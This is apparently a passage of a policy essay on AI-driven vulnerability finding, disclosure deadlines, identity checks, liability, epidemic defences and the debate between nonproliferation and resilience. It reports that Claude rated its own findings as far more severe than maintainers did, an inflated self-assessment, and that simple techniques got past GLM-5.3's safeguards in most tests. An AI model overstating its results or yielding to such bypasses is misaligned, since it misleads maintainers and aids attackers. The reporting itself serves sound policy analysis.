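The companies have since given more people access. In June, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, although organisations have to register to use its strongest hacking models. In October, Anthropic combined its access programmes into one scheme with three levels, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

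### The burden on maintainers

Checking a report takes time even when the reported flaw isn't real. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

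Cornelißen's own scanning project checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported only 120 flaws, but maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is much smaller, and he has an interest in its reputation, but its results suggest that defenders may gain more from fewer, better reports.

Anthropic accepts that human review is the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that staff and outside experts had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. The new service scans a project for free if its maintainers ask.

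Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy no longer protects users for three months. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, though some may be repeated reports.

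A shorter deadline pressures companies that would otherwise delay, but it could let attackers learn of a flaw before an unpaid maintainer with a long queue has fixed it. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by sending a proposed patch with each report when it can, and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

Since few people own enough chips to train or run a large model, a government could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents chips from them, as banks verify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. It would also have made companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rule had not been finalized when President Biden left office a year later.

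Identity checks would cover attackers who rent computing power, including those who use an open model to avoid an AI company's logs. They would miss anyone who owns a suitable machine. A requirement to report large training runs would miss anyone who only runs a finished model.

There is little direct evidence on how well the checks would work for AI, and evidence from elsewhere is discouraging. In a study published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up anonymous companies for them. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, although international standards required it. AI companies seem to have similar trouble, since Anthropic linked thousands of fraudulent accounts to the copying of Claude. Checks would probably stop careless amateurs more often than organised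 criminals or states.

### Monitoring hosted models

Refusals, logs and account bans work on anyone who uses a company's hosted service, from amateurs to states. Anthropic caught an extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025, but only after the attacks.

There is better evidence that safeguards make misuse harder. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic ran the tests and competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, though SaferAI found a similar difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude.

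A company that hosts an open model can add its own monitoring. But Saxe expects criminals to set up unmonitored services, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords to each other. So as the best open model becomes more capable, fewer attackers have a reason to use a monitored model.

### Liability and criminal law

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. People who are injured or lose property or data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The maker remains fully liable to these people even if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

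This could speed up security fixes, but it is too new for anyone to have measured the effect. It reaches companies that have money and do business in Europe, but is little use against a lone developer who can't pay. It also exempts open-source software developed outside any business, where Anthropic's findings have been fixed most slowly. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable, so it has a reason to help fix it.

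Governments can prosecute individuals who misuse AI. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man with no technical background of making ransomware with the help of AI chatbots. Bernardi and colleagues classify punishment as a form of avoidance, because it mainly serves to deter others. They also propose international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists, since hackers often work from countries that won't extradite them. The threat of punishment does not stop someone who expects to die in the attack, or a state that protects its own hackers.

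### Defences against epidemics

Public-health measures protect people from a germ whether it came from a terrorist, a state, a laboratory accident or nature, so they are easier to justify than measures that help only if someone attacks. DNA synthesis screening can stop some attackers before an outbreak, but only public-health measures protect people once one has begun.

In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered booster vaccines to the city's young children before anyone there was known to have been paralysed. But the laboratories already knew how to test for polio. To detect an unfamiliar germ, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and recognise something unusual in it, which costs more and is less proven.

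Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to identify them. In a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35% of the animals, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. Results in people are less clear. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, perhaps because residents also catch infections in rooms without lamps. Air cleaning would therefore need to cover most of the places where people meet, and it would do nothing against germs that spread through food or touch.

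Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment and drugs that work against many viruses, while noting that she is not a biosecurity expert.

### When warning is not enough

A buffer of a few months is useful only if defenders can do something in that time. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccine faster than any earlier vaccine, but it still took nearly 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval, which is longer than the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models. Improving the air in millions of buildings would take years. A government that starts preparing only after a model shows a dangerous biological skill is likely to be too late. Some attacks may also be so much easier than the defence against them that even a long warning would not help.

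Some software flaws also take a long time to fix. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in a technical standard that many products share, can't always be fixed within its new deadlines. Power companies and hospitals can prepare by adopting defences that don't depend on a patch for each flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a buffer that ends too early can't be restored. A buffer can also end without a new model if, as Toner worries, someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this because it shares a base model with GLM-5.2, which was already public.

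Toner doesn't claim that adaptation is sure to work, and she is pessimistic about our prospects if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In Toner's summary of their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. Much like Bostrom, they reason that some people are bound to try and that a single success could be catastrophic.

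The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and would leave a few companies in control of AI, so that one failure could affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help criminals, because it often lacks information about what its work is for. For example, an email written to trick someone may look the same as an honest one. They think it is better to stop deceptive emails at the email service or the victim's employer, where people have used defences against them for years.

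The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those efforts were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but a model that anyone can download has no comparable ingredient.

Much of the dispute is factual and concerns how long governments can keep a capability away from small groups. For hacking in 2026, the delay was about five months, but neither the US nor the Chinese government had made a determined effort to stop publication. If they did so together, the delay might be much longer, which would support Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's position.

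They also disagree about how much damage a first attack would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on society learning from smaller failures. That is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, where victims can restore their systems and others can learn from the attack. It is much less reassuring if the first serious biological attack could kill millions.

The risk also depends on how many people would use the capability if they had it. There have apparently been no serious attacks using GLM-5.3, which is mild evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that practical obstacles will remain even when a model is capable. It is much weaker evidence about biological attacks, where one determined group could be enough to cause serious harm.

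The two sides may disagree less in practice than it seems. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She could accept such a delay. In Glasswing's case, an extra year would have given volunteer maintainers more than three times as long to fix their software before GLM-5.3 came out.
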